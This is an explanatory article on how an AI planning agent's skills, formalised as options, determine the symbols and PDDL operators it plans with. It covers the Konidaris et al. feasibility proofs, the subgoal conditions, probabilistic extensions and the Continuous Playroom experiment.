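# How an AI agent's learned skills shape the concepts it plans with

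## Skills, symbols and plans

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out, before acting, a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. The system that plans is called an agent, and it may be a robot or a program in a simulated world. An agent needs actions to choose from and a way of describing the world that lets it predict when each action will work and what the action will change. For example, a robot that can open cupboards can use the concept of a closed cupboard, because opening works only on cupboards that are closed.

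For most of the field's history, designers wrote these concepts by hand. In one line of research, which began with a 2014 conference paper, the agent derives them from its skills (reusable behaviours it already has, such as opening a cupboard or picking up a bottle). The fullest statement of the idea is *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), a journal article by Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez of Brown University and MIT.

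### Planning with pixels and motor commands

A robot receives camera images and joint angles, and it acts by sending signals to its motors. In principle it could plan in those terms. Konidaris and colleagues compare this to a hungry student who looks for lunch by planning every footstep to a restaurant and predicting in detail everything they will see on the way. The student does eventually have to take those footsteps, but nobody could choose a restaurant by planning at that level of detail.

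Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, makes a similar point with chess. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, received the board as an 8-by-8 grid and chose among legal moves. A robot in front of a real chessboard receives a photograph and can only move its joints. The same position looks different depending on the lighting, the viewing angle and the set of pieces, none of which matters to the game. AlphaZero's designers removed these irrelevant differences in advance, but a general-purpose robot would have to do that for itself.

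Planning one small step at a time has two standard difficulties. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten commands available at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps and 10^75 sequences of seventy-five. Prediction errors also accumulate, because the agent predicts each step from its prediction of the step before.

Neural networks that learn to predict the world from images still run into both problems. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) includes a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. A planner with a single, fine-grained level succeeded in 84% of trials when the goal was 25 time steps away, but in only 17% when it was 75 steps away. Adding a coarser level raised the 75-step figure to 61%. On a real robot arm, the single-level planner never picked up an object and put it down in the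 right place, while the two-level version did so in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box. This failure has less to do with length than with the arm having to move away from the goal for a while, because a planner that scores its options by closeness to the goal gets stuck. The single-level planner did manage to move drawers that needed only a straight push or pull.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of gap for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, which succeeded 18% of the time with one level of planning and 73% with three. Neither of these systems uses symbols, and their coarser levels are vectors inside a neural network. The results are good evidence that an agent needs some coarser level of description, but they don't show what form it should take.

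### What a skill is

The usual formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn behaviour from rewards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a skill an option and define it by three components:

- The **policy** (π) is the rule that picks the next low-level action in each state. A state here is a complete, detailed description of the agent's situation at one moment.
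- The **initiation set** (I) contains the states from which the agent can run the skill.
- The **termination condition** (β) gives, for every state, the probability that the skill stops there.

One of their examples is opening a door. The policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, the initiation set contains states in which there is a door, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. Another is a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger. The initiation set for docking contains only the states in which the charger is in sight, so nobody has to specify what the policy should do anywhere else. The skill stops when the robot has docked or loses sight of the charger.

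To run a skill, the agent checks that its current state belongs to I, acts according to π, and after each step stops with probability β. Once it stops, it picks another skill. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) notes that this may reduce hundreds of small steps to a handful of decisions. It also notes that an agent restricted to a fixed door-opening skill may never find the unusual push and jiggle that a sticking door may need.

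Skills shorten plans, but they don't by themselves simplify the world in which the agent plans. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, stresses that an agent with only skills, however good, must still reason about the original states, including pixels and joint angles. Suppose a robot in a corridor wants to know whether it will be able to pick up a bottle after opening the kitchen cupboard. Konidaris and colleagues assume that a robot can test whether a skill will run in its current situation, but has no complete list of the situations in which the skill would run. The test doesn't help in the corridor, because the robot isn't in front of the open cupboard yet. It needs a way to reason about situations it hasn't reached.

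### Symbols and operators

A symbol, in the classical sense that Konidaris and colleagues adopt, is a name for a set of states. Their example, AtTable13, names all the states in which a robot counts as being at one particular table. The agent can store this set as a test, a program that takes the current sensor readings and returns yes or no. The link between the name and what the agent senses is the symbol's grounding. All the symbols an agent plans with make up its vocabulary.

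Nothing in a camera image marks the boundary between a closed door and an open one. A person or an algorithm has to decide that the distinction is worth drawing and where it falls, such as whether a door ajar by two centimetres counts as open. Each name then stands for a set of states, and logical operations on the names correspond to operations on the sets. "AtTable13 and DoorClosed" refers to the states that belong to both sets, and "not DoorClosed" refers to all the states outside the DoorClosed set. This lets an agent reason with the names alone and leave the sensor data aside until it acts.

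A predicate is a symbol with slots for objects. DoorClosed(x) becomes a definite yes-or-no statement when a particular door takes the place of x, so three doors need one predicate and not three separate symbols. An operator is a description of a skill in this vocabulary. It lists the preconditions, which must hold before the agent runs the skill, and the effects, which are the statements that the skill makes true or false. Here is the operator for opening a door, adapted from Konidaris and colleagues:

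| OpenDoor(x) | |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | DoorUnlocked(x), DoorClosed(x) |
| Makes true | nothing |
| Makes false | DoorClosed(x) |

The "makes true" line is empty because this vocabulary has no separate word for "open", so an open door is one that is not closed. Anything not listed in the operator stays the same, so a door that was unlocked before the robot opened it is still unlocked afterwards.

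People use such operators by giving them to a general-purpose planner, a program with no built-in knowledge of doors or robots. The standard language for this is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Drew McDermott and colleagues defined it in 1998 for the first international planning competition, according to *PDDL papers*, a list on the website of the planning conference ICAPS. A PDDL description has one part for the predicates and operators, which stay the same from task to task, and another for the objects, the starting situation and the goal.

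Suppose door A is closed and locked, and the goal is for it not to be closed. With OpenDoor as its only operator, the planner finds no plan, because the precondition DoorUnlocked(A) is false and no operator can make it true. Now add an operator UnlockDoor(x) that makes DoorUnlocked(x) true. The planner tries it on door A and reaches a new symbolic situation where both preconditions of OpenDoor(A) hold. It then applies OpenDoor(A), reaches the goal and returns the plan "UnlockDoor(A), OpenDoor(A)". Throughout, the planner only checks and updates a short list of true statements. Practical planners follow the same steps but use clever search methods, since the lists can get long and the branches numerous.

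A plan can fail if its operators are inaccurate or incomplete. If the real door has a bolt that no predicate represents, the planner will still return the same two steps, and the door won't open when the robot pulls it.

Real skills also fail sometimes, so planning with them requires probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (2019) states that a description good enough for planning must let the agent calculate how likely a plan is to run to the end. A precondition then becomes the probability that the skill can run, and an effect becomes a probability distribution over the states in which the skill may leave the agent. Symbols can therefore name distributions as well as sets.

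### The key and the lock

Konidaris and colleagues introduce their proposal with the example of a robot that must fetch a key and use it to open a lock. In the first of three versions, the robot is a marker on a small grid. In the second, the grid is much larger, so there are many more states. In the third, it is a physical robot with cameras and with joints that move through a continuous range of positions. Planning with low-level actions gets harder with each version, and drastically harder with the physical robot.

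Then each robot gets the same four skills: go to the key, go to the lock, pick up the key, open the lock. In all three versions, four yes-or-no variables are now enough for planning. They record whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open. Written out as operators, the skills look roughly like this, on the assumption that the key starts out some distance from the lock:

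| Skill | Works when | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the key | robot does not hold the key | near the key; no longer next to the lock |
| Pick up the key | near the key | holds the key |
| Go to the lock | always | next to the lock; no longer near the key, unless carrying it |
| Open the lock | next to the lock and holding the key | lock is open |

Four yes-or-no variables allow at most sixteen combinations, so the plan is easy to find. The table includes neither the size of the grid nor the number of joints.

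The complexity has moved into the skills. Getting a physical robot to pick up a key reliably is a serious engineering problem, and Konidaris and colleagues say that more sensors and motors make the skills harder to create. They argue that once the skills exist, the planner no longer has to deal with that complexity. The key and the lock are an illustration, and its four variables come from the people who devised it, not from an algorithm.

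### How much do the skills settle?

The example suggests that those four variables suffice because of the skills. This suggestion has two readings, one much stronger than the other.

The weaker claim is that an agent's skills determine which distinctions it must track. A robot that can pick up a key has to distinguish states where picking it up will work from states where it won't. If it ignores the difference, it will eventually accept a plan that fails. Konidaris and colleagues prove a claim of this kind, and write that high-level skills "induce abstract representations".

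The stronger claim is that the skills fix the whole vocabulary, down to the individual symbols and what each one covers. Konidaris came close to this in 2015, when he wrote that "the skills determine the representation" and that building it involves "no degrees of freedom or design choices". On this view, all the interesting decisions are about which skills to acquire. In Brown University's 2018 statement announcing the journal article, he makes the weaker claim that a robot with motor skills can construct a "compatible" representation, one that is provably suitable for planning with those skills.

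Someone can accept the first claim without the second. In the key and lock example, a designer could replace the two variables for "near the key" and "next to the lock" with a single variable for the robot's location, with the values "key", "lock" and "elsewhere". If the robot also tracks whether it is carrying the key, this draws all the distinctions that the four skills require, but it is a different vocabulary and gives a planner different operators.

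Konidaris observes that an agent can also start from concepts, rather than from skills, and then look for skills that move it between them. But the agent may then have neat concepts that no achievable behaviour connects. Starting from skills avoids this problem because every concept corresponds to something the agent can do, but it depends on having good skills, which are very hard to find.

Klissarov and colleagues hope that people will be able to read the resulting plans, at least for some systems. An onlooker learns far more from "reach the stairs" followed by "descend to the first floor" than from a list of joint forces, and someone who can follow a plan can also correct it. *SkillWrapper* (2025) presents a method that learns symbols for skills whose inner workings it cannot inspect, and claims that people can interpret those symbols.

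The planner would return the same plans just as fast if DoorClosed were renamed "symbol 4" throughout the operators above, but a human reader would lose nearly all of the meaning. Learned symbols often start out without meaningful names. Konidaris reproduces a model of cupboard-opening that a robot learned from its own experience, in which the skill switches symbol 4 off and symbol 5 on. The reader learns that these mean "closed" and "open" from pictures of sensor data and a caption that a person wrote.

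## Why an agent's skills fix the distinctions it must track

The claim that an agent's skills determine which distinctions it must track rests on a short proof about plans. Konidaris and colleagues start with what the agent needs its vocabulary for, which in the simplest case is judging whether a given plan is certain to run from beginning to end. They work out which sets of states that judgement depends on, then argue that no agent can plan without them.

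A plan here is a fixed sequence of skills. It starts from a set of states Z, because the agent may know only roughly which state it will be in. The plan is feasible if, whatever happens along the way, the agent can start the next skill. Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as an imaginary last skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states, so a feasible plan that ends with this skill is certain to reach the goal.

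### Testing a plan with two skills

Take an invented robot in a corridor ten metres long, with a closed door in the side wall at the 8-metre mark. For now, the robot's state is just its position along the corridor. It has two skills:

| Skill | Where it can start | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Go to door | anywhere in the corridor | between 7.80 and 8.20 m |
| Open door | between 7.50 and 8.50 m | where it started, with the door open |

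Suppose the robot starts somewhere between 2 and 3 m. The plan "go to door, open door" is feasible, meaning it is certain to run, because each skill can start wherever the robot might be at that point. "Go to door" can start from every position between 2 and 3 m. The positions where the robot might then stop, called the image of the starting set, run from 7.80 to 8.20 m. They all lie between 7.50 and 8.50 m, where "open door" can start.

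Write o₁ and o₂ for the two skills, I₁ and I₂ for their initiation sets, and Im(Z, o₁) for the image of Z under the first skill. The plan is feasible if and only if

Z ⊆ I₁ and Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I₂,

where ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". The image contains every state that the skill has some chance of reaching from at least one state in Z, however small the chance. That is why an overlap between the image and I₂ isn't enough. If "go to door" stopped at 7.40 m once in a thousand runs, the plan would fail the test.

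For longer plans, the agent repeats the step. It sets Z₀ = Z, computes Z₁ = Im(Z₀, o₁), Z₂ = Im(Z₁, o₂) and so on, and checks each time that the current set lies inside the next skill's initiation set. A plan of n skills is feasible if and only if Z₀ ⊆ I₁, Z₁ ⊆ I₂, and so on up to Zₙ₋₁ ⊆ Iₙ. This procedure proves Theorem 1 of *From Skills to Symbols*: an agent that can represent every skill's initiation set and compute images can determine whether any plan is feasible from any starting set.

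"Feasible" means only that each skill can start. A skill may still fail after starting, and its image includes those bad outcomes, which may prevent the next skill from starting. *SkillWrapper* defines a skill's initiation set more strictly, to include only the states from which the skill succeeds.

By the theorem, the corridor robot needs only one symbol, "at the door", to judge every plan that finishes once the door is open. Each such plan consists of "open door", possibly after one or more runs of "go to door". The symbol covers positions from 7.50 to 8.50 m. "Open door" requires it to be true, and "go to door" makes it true. The robot can therefore sort infinitely many positions into two cases, at the door or not, and ignore the difference between 7.92 and 8.11 m or between 2 and 3 m.

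### Are these sets necessary?

Theorem 1 establishes that initiation sets and images are sufficient. In their 2018 article, Konidaris and colleagues also claim that they are necessary, and give a two-sentence argument. The test passes if and only if the plan is feasible, so, they argue, any other correct test must express the same conditions for each pair of successive skills. Elsewhere in the article, they write that any other proof of feasibility must be either incorrect or "isomorphic" (the same structure under different names).

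This argument has a gap, because two tests can agree about every plan but compute their answers differently. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) concede this in the original conference paper, *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*. They describe an environment in which every skill flips a set of bits that record which skills can run next, so an agent could read the bits and never compute an image. They reply that for any alternative test, an adversary could construct an environment in which that test gives wrong answers. They don't spell out the construction, and the 2018 article omits both the concession and the reply.

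Even if the adversary always succeeds, the reply is about methods that must work in every possible environment, whereas a robot works in only one. If that environment contains such bits, the robot can rely on them, and it loses nothing by failing in environments it will never enter.

Even in a single environment, though, an agent must make certain distinctions to answer correctly whether each plan is feasible. Suppose the corridor robot is asked about the one-step plan "open door" from each position. The right answer is yes between 7.50 and 8.50 m and no everywhere else. A robot that gets all of these right has the initiation set of "open door" in some form, whatever goes on inside it. More generally, an agent must treat two states differently if some plan is certain to run from one but not the other, and can otherwise treat them as the same. (Sets of starting states add no further distinctions,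 because a plan is feasible from a set exactly when it is feasible from each member.) This result is weaker than the one Konidaris and colleagues state, but it doesn't need the adversary, and it is enough to support the claim that skills determine which distinctions matter.

By the same standard, the agent only needs to know which initiation sets each image fits inside, not the exact image. Konidaris and colleagues use this later in their article, where they define two grades of accuracy for a symbolic model. A model is sound if the set of states it predicts after a plan is exactly the set the agent could be in. It is suitable if the predicted set may be wrong, but never in a way that changes the answer to whether another skill can run. They accept suitable models for planning, so exact images can't be strictly necessary.

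The argument also depends on which plans and starting states the agent has to consider. Konidaris and colleagues require it to judge every possible plan from every possible set of starting states. Suppose instead that the corridor robot always starts from a charger at the 1-metre mark. It then opens the door only after going to it, and it never has to decide what it could do from 7.60 m. Its symbol "at the door" could cover 7.50 to 8.50 m, 7.80 to 8.20 m, or anything in between, and the robot would still correctly judge every plan it considered. It needs the wider boundary only if it must also judge plans that start at 7.60 m.

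More demanding questions require finer distinctions. Feasibility doesn't depend on time or effort, so the positions 2 m and 7 m count as equivalent even though the walk from 2 m is much longer. A robot that prefers quick plans has to distinguish them. To allow for this, Konidaris and colleagues add a separate calculation of expected reward, in which the penalty for using a skill can depend on where it starts.

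An agent's skills determine the minimum distinctions its vocabulary must make, but as in the key and lock example, many different sets of symbols can make them. The corridor robot could even track more than it needs to, such as its position to the nearest millimetre. With a perfect model of its skills, it would still judge every plan correctly, but more slowly.

The 2014 paper contains both versions of the claim. Its introduction says that the environment and the actions "completely determine the symbolic representation required for planning", while its conclusion says that they "completely determine an appropriate symbolic representation". The proof supports the conclusion's wording. The 2018 article points out one of the free choices. Its models represent an agent's situation as the overlap of the sets of states named by the symbols that are currently true, and they ignore false symbols.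 Konidaris and colleagues mention that false symbols could also be used to exclude the states they name, but say they chose their scheme because it leads to natural operators.

### When the starting point stops mattering

An agent can apply the test only if it can compute images, and some images have no compact description. Konidaris and colleagues imagine a skill that sends each state to its own arbitrary successor. To predict where this skill leads, the agent would need a list that pairs every state with its successor, and with continuous positions the list would be infinite. Because the pairs follow no pattern, no set of concepts can summarise them.

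Real skills can come close to this. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that uses a path-finding program to reach for an object and grasp it. The arm can start the grasp only if there is a clear path through everything on the shelf, and the hand's final position may depend on where it began and how high the shelf is. They call this problem "fundamental and intractable" and expect agents to settle for approximations.

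Many skills are better behaved because somebody designed or trained them to reach a particular subgoal. A robot that steers towards a door and corrects its course as it goes will end up in roughly the same place from almost anywhere. For such a skill, the agent can replace all the different images with one set, the effect set, which contains every state the skill might lead to from anywhere in its initiation set. The subgoal condition, which comes in two strengths, defines when this replacement is safe:

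- Under the **strong subgoal condition**, the image is the same whatever the starting set, so it always equals the effect set.
- Under the **weak subgoal condition**, the image may vary with the starting set, but it fits inside another skill's initiation set exactly when the effect set does. This has to hold for every skill in the repertoire.

Suppose the corridor robot stops between 7.80 and 8.00 m when it approaches the door from the left, and between 8.00 and 8.20 m from the right. The strong condition fails, but the weak condition holds because "open door" can start from either side and "go to door" can start from anywhere. Konidaris and colleagues describe the same thing in a simulated playroom, where an agent moves a hand over a red button. The hand stops slightly to the left or right depending on where it came from, but the agent can press the button either way. *Active Exploration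 for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) states the assumption plainly: the exact state in which a skill starts doesn't really affect which skills can run afterwards.

If the weak condition fails and an agent uses effect sets anyway, it may reject plans that would have worked, because it allows for outcomes that can't occur from where it starts. But it will never accept a plan that could leave it outside the next skill's initiation set. The effect set contains every image, so if the effect set fits inside an initiation set, every image does too.

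Whether a skill meets the weak condition depends on both the skill and the rest of the repertoire. Adding a third skill that could start at 7.90 m but not at 8.10 m would break the condition for "go to door", even if "go to door" stayed the same. A skill like "walk through the door you are facing" fails more simply, because it leads to different rooms from different places, and different skills will be available in each room. If there are only a few doors, the agent can treat the skill as a separate case for each one (partitioning), and each case may then meet the condition.

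### The plan graph

If every skill meets the weak subgoal condition, an agent with n skills needs 2n symbols, one for each skill's initiation set and one for each skill's effect set (Konidaris). Apart from checking the starting set, the agent only needs to test whether the effect set of skill i lies inside the initiation set of skill j. There are n² such tests, so the agent can run them all in advance and store the results.

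Konidaris and colleagues store the test results as a plan graph, with one point for each skill and an arrow from skill i to skill j wherever the test succeeds. A plan is feasible if its starting set lies inside the first skill's initiation set and there is an arrow from each skill to the next. The agent can then plan by finding a route through the graph, without consulting its sensor-level tests during the search. One of their diagrams shows four skills in a two-dimensional space. Two of the regions overlap, but neither contains the other. The graph has no arrow there because the agent might end up outside the overlap.

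Each point in the graph represents the situation in which a particular skill has just finished. If the conditions hold, the last skill run determines which skills can run next. The corridor robot could therefore plan with the symbol "has just gone to the door" instead of "at the door". This is rather odd for a human reader, but it works equally well for every step after the first.

This simplicity limits what the agent can aim for. A goal is treated as an imaginary skill whose initiation set is the set of goal states, so the agent can plan to reach a goal only if some skill's effect set fits entirely inside it. The corridor robot always stops within 20 cm of the 8-metre mark, so it can plan to be within 30 cm of the mark but not within 5 cm. It may well stop at 8.02 m on a given occasion, but no sequence of its skills guarantees stopping within 5 cm. The robot would need a more precise skill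 to reach the finer goal reliably, since new symbols would only let it describe that goal.

### Skills that change only part of the world

So far, each skill has determined the entire state in which it ends. That is reasonable for a robot that only has to track its own position. A robot in a room full of objects also has to track the objects, and no skill moves all of them at once.

Suppose the robot's state in the corridor now includes the door's angle as well as the robot's position, and "open door" requires the robot to be in place and the door to be closed. "Go to door" works whether the door is open or closed and doesn't move it, so its effect set contains both open-door and closed-door states. The open-door states fall outside the initiation set of "open door", so the plan graph has no arrow from "go to door" to "open door". As a result, the robot can't plan to walk to a closed door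 and open it, even though its skills allow it to do so.

Konidaris and colleagues handle such skills by listing the variables that each one changes. They call this list the skill's mask. The skill sends the variables in the mask to a subgoal and leaves the rest alone, which gives a formula for the image:

Im(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Project(X, mask(o)).

Projecting a variable out of a set drops every restriction on that variable and keeps the others. The sign ∩ means that a state must belong to both sets. For example, the robot might start in "between 2 and 3 m, door closed" and apply "go to door". That skill's mask contains only the robot's position, so projection leaves "anywhere, door closed". Intersecting this with the effect set gives "between 7.80 and 8.20 m, door closed", which fits inside the initiation set of "open door". When the robot then opens the door, the same calculation replaces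 the door's angle and keeps the robot's position.

The robot now has to track two symbols separately, "at the door" and "door closed". Knowing which skill ran last is no longer enough, because whether the door is closed depends on what the robot did earlier. A list of true statements, updated by operators, therefore replaces the plan graph. Konidaris and colleagues observe that planners built on such operators have always assumed skills of roughly this form. The two subgoal conditions still apply, with the formula above in place of the plain effect set. Konidaris and colleagues prove that the resulting symbolic model is sound under the strong version of the conditions and suitable under the weak version.

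### From certainty to probability

Sets work badly once the agent has to learn them from experience. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez give three reasons in *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*: the agent plans as if its learned sets were exactly right, it gives a one-in-a-thousand outcome the same weight as the usual one, and it can only sort plans into those that are certain to run and those that are not. Suppose the corridor robot learns from a limited number of trials that "open door" can start between 7.83 and 8.50 m, when the true range begins at 7.50 m. Because "go to door" may stop at 7.80 m, 3 cm short of the learned range, the robot will reject a plan that always works.

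The probabilistic version keeps the same chain of steps, with Z₀ now a distribution over starting states and P(s ∈ I) the probability that a skill can start in state s. In the underlying theory a skill either can or can't start in a given state, so this probability expresses the agent's uncertainty about states it hasn't tried. The chance that the first skill can start is

e₁ = ∫ P(s ∈ I₁) Z₀(s) ds,

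which is an average over all the states the agent might be in, weighted by how likely each one is. The image becomes a distribution too:

Z₁(s′) = ∫ P(s′ | s, o₁) P(s ∈ I₁) Z₀(s) ds ÷ e₁.

The integral adds up all the ways of arriving in state s′. Dividing by e₁ restricts the result to runs in which the first skill could start. The probability that the second skill can start, e₂, comes from the same kind of average over Z₁. The probability that the whole plan runs is the product e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ.

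If the corridor robot's wheels are worn, "go to door" might now stop it anywhere between 7.40 and 8.20 m, with equal probability. "Open door" still needs a position between 7.50 and 8.50 m, which covers 0.70 m of that 0.80 m range, or 87.5%. If the robot is 96% sure that "go to door" can start, the plan can run with probability 0.96 × 0.875 = 0.84, whereas under the earlier test it would have counted as infeasible.

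The chances of each skill starting multiply, so a plan becomes less likely to run to the end as it gets longer. A plan of twenty skills, each with a 95% chance of starting, runs to the end only about 36% of the time. Konidaris and colleagues conclude that good skills for planning are shaped like funnels, able to start in many states and reliably finish in few.

The subgoal conditions also have probabilistic versions. The strong one requires the distribution of end states to be the same wherever the skill starts, which *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* writes as Pr(s′ | s, o) = Pr(s′ | o). This is stricter than the version with sets, where the possible end states had to be the same but their likelihoods could differ. The weak one lets the distribution vary as long as the chance of running each possible next skill stays the same. Each arrow in the plan graph then has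 a probability, and the agent multiplies these along a route.

For this version, Konidaris and colleagues prove sufficiency and don't claim necessity. Later papers are less careful about this distinction. In a passage about calculating probabilities, *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* calls it "necessary (and sufficient)" to learn when a skill can run and what it leads to. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) also treats it as established that a sound and complete representation must be able to estimate where each skill starts and ends.

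A strict requirement of this kind would also be impractical. If the agent had to get every probability exactly right, it would have to distinguish any two states from which some plan had even slightly different chances of success. If "open door" worked 98.1% of the time from 7.95 m and 98.2% of the time from 7.96 m, no single symbol could cover both positions. Somebody has to decide how large a difference justifies a separate concept, because the skills alone don't determine it.

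Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, do prove a result in both directions, for a more demanding task. Their agent must predict the full distribution of detailed states after any sequence of skills, not only whether the sequence will run. It compresses each state s into a shorter vector φ(s) and plans with the vectors. They prove that its predictions match the real environment if and only if φ(s) keeps enough information to determine, for every skill, whether it can start in s and how likely each resulting state is.

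Many different compressions pass this test. Re-encoding the vectors reversibly keeps the same information, and even the uncompressed state passes, since it discards nothing. Here too, the skills determine what the description must preserve but not its form. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris use continuous vectors learned by a neural network, with no symbols, and test them in simulated mazes and a pinball game where planning with the given skills requires continuous descriptions. A learned φ satisfies the conditions only approximately, so they also derive a limit on how much worse the resulting plans can be.

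They recover discrete symbols as a special case, in which a finite number of abstract states is enough, and tie this case to the strong subgoal condition. Strictly, a finite number of abstract states also allows a skill to have several cases, as long as the distribution of end states is fixed within each case. To build a finite vocabulary, an agent therefore has to find those cases in its own experience.

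## How a planning vocabulary is built from skill executions

An agent can find these cases by running its skills and recording what happens. Konidaris and colleagues give a procedure that turns such records into PDDL operators. The agent first works out which variables each skill changes, then splits any skill that behaves differently in different places. It groups the variables, creates symbols from the states where skills end, and writes the operators. Once the agent knows the initiation set, effect set and mask of every skill, it can compute the rest without more data.

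The corridor robot can illustrate the steps if it gets a slightly richer world. Its state now has three variables (its position, its heading and the angle of the door), and it has four skills:

| Skill | Where it can start | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to door | anywhere | position to 7.80–8.20 m, heading to face the door |
| Go to charger | anywhere | position to 0.90–1.10 m, heading to face the charger |
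| Open door | 7.50–8.50 m, facing the door, door closed | door angle to 85–90° |
| Close door | 7.50–8.50 m, facing the door, door open | door angle to 0–1° |

### Recording runs and finding masks

In each state it visits, the agent records which skills can run there. This gives it positive and negative examples of every skill's initiation set. Each time it runs a skill, it also records the state before, the state after and the reward. The "after" states are examples of the skill's effect set.

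An agent can learn a skill's effects from records of actual runs, provided there are enough of them. It can't rely on the skill's termination condition alone. According to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a skill may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed. The termination condition may also include states that the skill never reaches.

To find a skill's mask, the agent compares the states before and after each run and lists the variables that differ. "Go to door" changes the agent's position and heading, and "open door" changes only the door's angle. Real sensors add small random differences, so the agent must decide how large a difference counts as a change. Andersen and Konidaris write in *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* that a principled approach would model the noise separately, but that a simple threshold often works.

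### Splitting skills into cases

If a skill fails the subgoal condition, the agent partitions it by sorting its starting states into classes. Writing C(s) for the class of state s, it needs

P(s′ | s, o) = P(s′ | o, C(s)).

The rest of the procedure treats each class as a separate skill. Konidaris and colleagues call finding these classes a major challenge in practice. For their experiments they used a simpler method that satisfies the condition only approximately:

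1. Sort the runs of a skill by mask, so that runs that changed different variables go into different groups.
2. Within each group, cluster the end states, and make each cluster a provisional case.
3. Compare the starting states of every pair of cases. If they overlap substantially, merge the shared runs into one case with several possible outcomes.
4. Give each outcome a probability equal to its share of the runs.

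The third step is needed for skills that involve luck. Suppose an agent jumps for a ledge and lands on it about half the time. Clustering by end state alone would produce two cases, "jump and land" and "jump and fall", as if the agent could choose between them. Because both cases start from the same place, the agent merges them into one case with two outcomes.

### Factors and symbols

The agent now groups its variables into factors. Two variables belong to the same factor if exactly the same skills change them, so a factor is the smallest piece of the state that a skill can overwrite. For the corridor robot, position and heading form one factor, because both "go to" skills change them together and the door skills change neither. The door angle is a factor by itself. If one skill changed only the heading, the robot would need three factors.

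The symbols come from the effect sets. Each skill here leaves one factor in a particular range of values, so the robot gets four symbols. A person might call them "at the door", "at the charger", "door open" and "door closed".

The door skills can start anywhere from 7.50 to 8.50 m, but the planning vocabulary has no symbol for this range because the only skill that takes the robot into it leaves the robot between 7.80 and 8.20 m.

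A skill that changes several factors needs only one symbol per factor if the factors are independent, meaning that every permitted value of one can occur with every permitted value of the others. If they are not independent, the number of symbols can grow very large. Suppose that in a fifth skill, the robot drives to the charger while pulling the door shut with a cord. If the cord jams, the robot stays at the door and the door stays open. The robot can end up at the charger with the door closed or at the door with the door open, but never at the charger with the door open. Separate symbols for position and door state would wrongly allow this last combination, so the robot needs a joint symbol that covers both factors.

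The robot also needs symbols for what is left of the joint symbol after a later skill overwrites part of it. If the robot then runs "go to door", it knows its position but still doesn't know the state of the door. Two dependent factors therefore need three symbols, the joint one and one for each factor alone. In general, k dependent factors could require up to 2ᵏ − 1 symbols, including the original joint symbol. Ten dependent factors could require 1,023 symbols and twenty could require more than a million, whereas independent factors would need ten and twenty.

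Konidaris and colleagues give the size of the whole vocabulary in the worst case as

O(F_I + 2^F_D),

where F_I is the number of symbols that come from independent factors and F_D is the number of factors in effect sets that can't be separated. They call the worst case "potentially disastrous". The method therefore suits agents that have few factors compared with variables, and whose skills affect those factors independently. Many skills should also end in the same places, because the agent discards duplicate symbols.

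### Writing the operators

The agent writes a skill's effects by sorting the existing symbols according to how many of their factors the skill changes. It makes the symbols for the skill's own effect set true. It makes a symbol false if the skill changes every factor the symbol describes, so "go to door" makes "at the charger" false. If the skill changes only some of those factors, as when "go to door" follows the cord skill, the agent replaces the symbol with one that describes only the unchanged factors. Symbols that describe none of the changed factors stay as they were.

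For the preconditions, the agent tries combinations of symbols, with at most one symbol for any factor, and checks which combinations lie entirely inside the skill's initiation set. "Open door" depends on both factors, so there are four combinations to try. Only "at the door" with "door closed" passes, and the robot writes a single operator:

| OpenDoor | |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | at the door, door closed |
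| Makes true | door open |
| Makes false | door closed |

If several combinations pass, the agent writes an operator for each, so there may be many more operators than skills. It then gives the operators to an ordinary planner.

### The Playroom, a model built by hand

Konidaris and colleagues first applied the procedure to the Continuous Playroom, a simulated room where an agent controls an eye, a hand and a marker. The room contains a monkey and five objects: a light switch, a bell, a ball, a red button and a green button. Fifteen skills move the eye, hand or marker to one of the objects, and five more interact with an object. The agent senses 33 numbers: 30 horizontal and vertical distances to the objects, the brightness of the light, the volume of the music and whether the monkey has cried out.

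The hardest goal is to make the monkey cry out, which happens if a ball hits the bell while the music is on and the light is off. The green button, which starts the music, works only when the light is on, so the agent has to turn on the light, start the music, turn off the light and throw the ball. It must also put its eye and hand on each object before using it, and its marker on the bell before throwing, which brings the plan to thirteen skills.

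Konidaris and colleagues wrote this model's masks, initiation sets and effect sets by hand, as small decision trees, and also supplied the partitioning. The five skills that move the eye each needed two cases, because moving the eye changes the brightness it senses only when the light is on. A short program then did the remaining steps in about half a second. It reduced the 33 features to 6 factors (one each for the eye's distances, the hand's distances, the marker's distances, the light, the music and the monkey) and produced 20 symbols.

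They gave the result to FF, a standard planner, and compared it with a simple planner that worked directly on the decision trees:

| Goal | Skills in the plan | FF with symbols | Simple planner with decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3 | 1.99 ms | 1.35 s |
| Music on | 6 | 2.30 ms | 2.12 s |
| Monkey cries out | 13 | 2.77 ms | 3.15 s |

FF was roughly a thousand times faster than the simple planner, but the symbols don't account for all of the speedup. FF also searches more cleverly, and Konidaris and colleagues admit that their other planner was naive. For the monkey goal, FF examined 30 situations and the simple planner examined 667. That accounts for a factor of about 22, and the remaining factor of about 50 comes from handling each situation faster.

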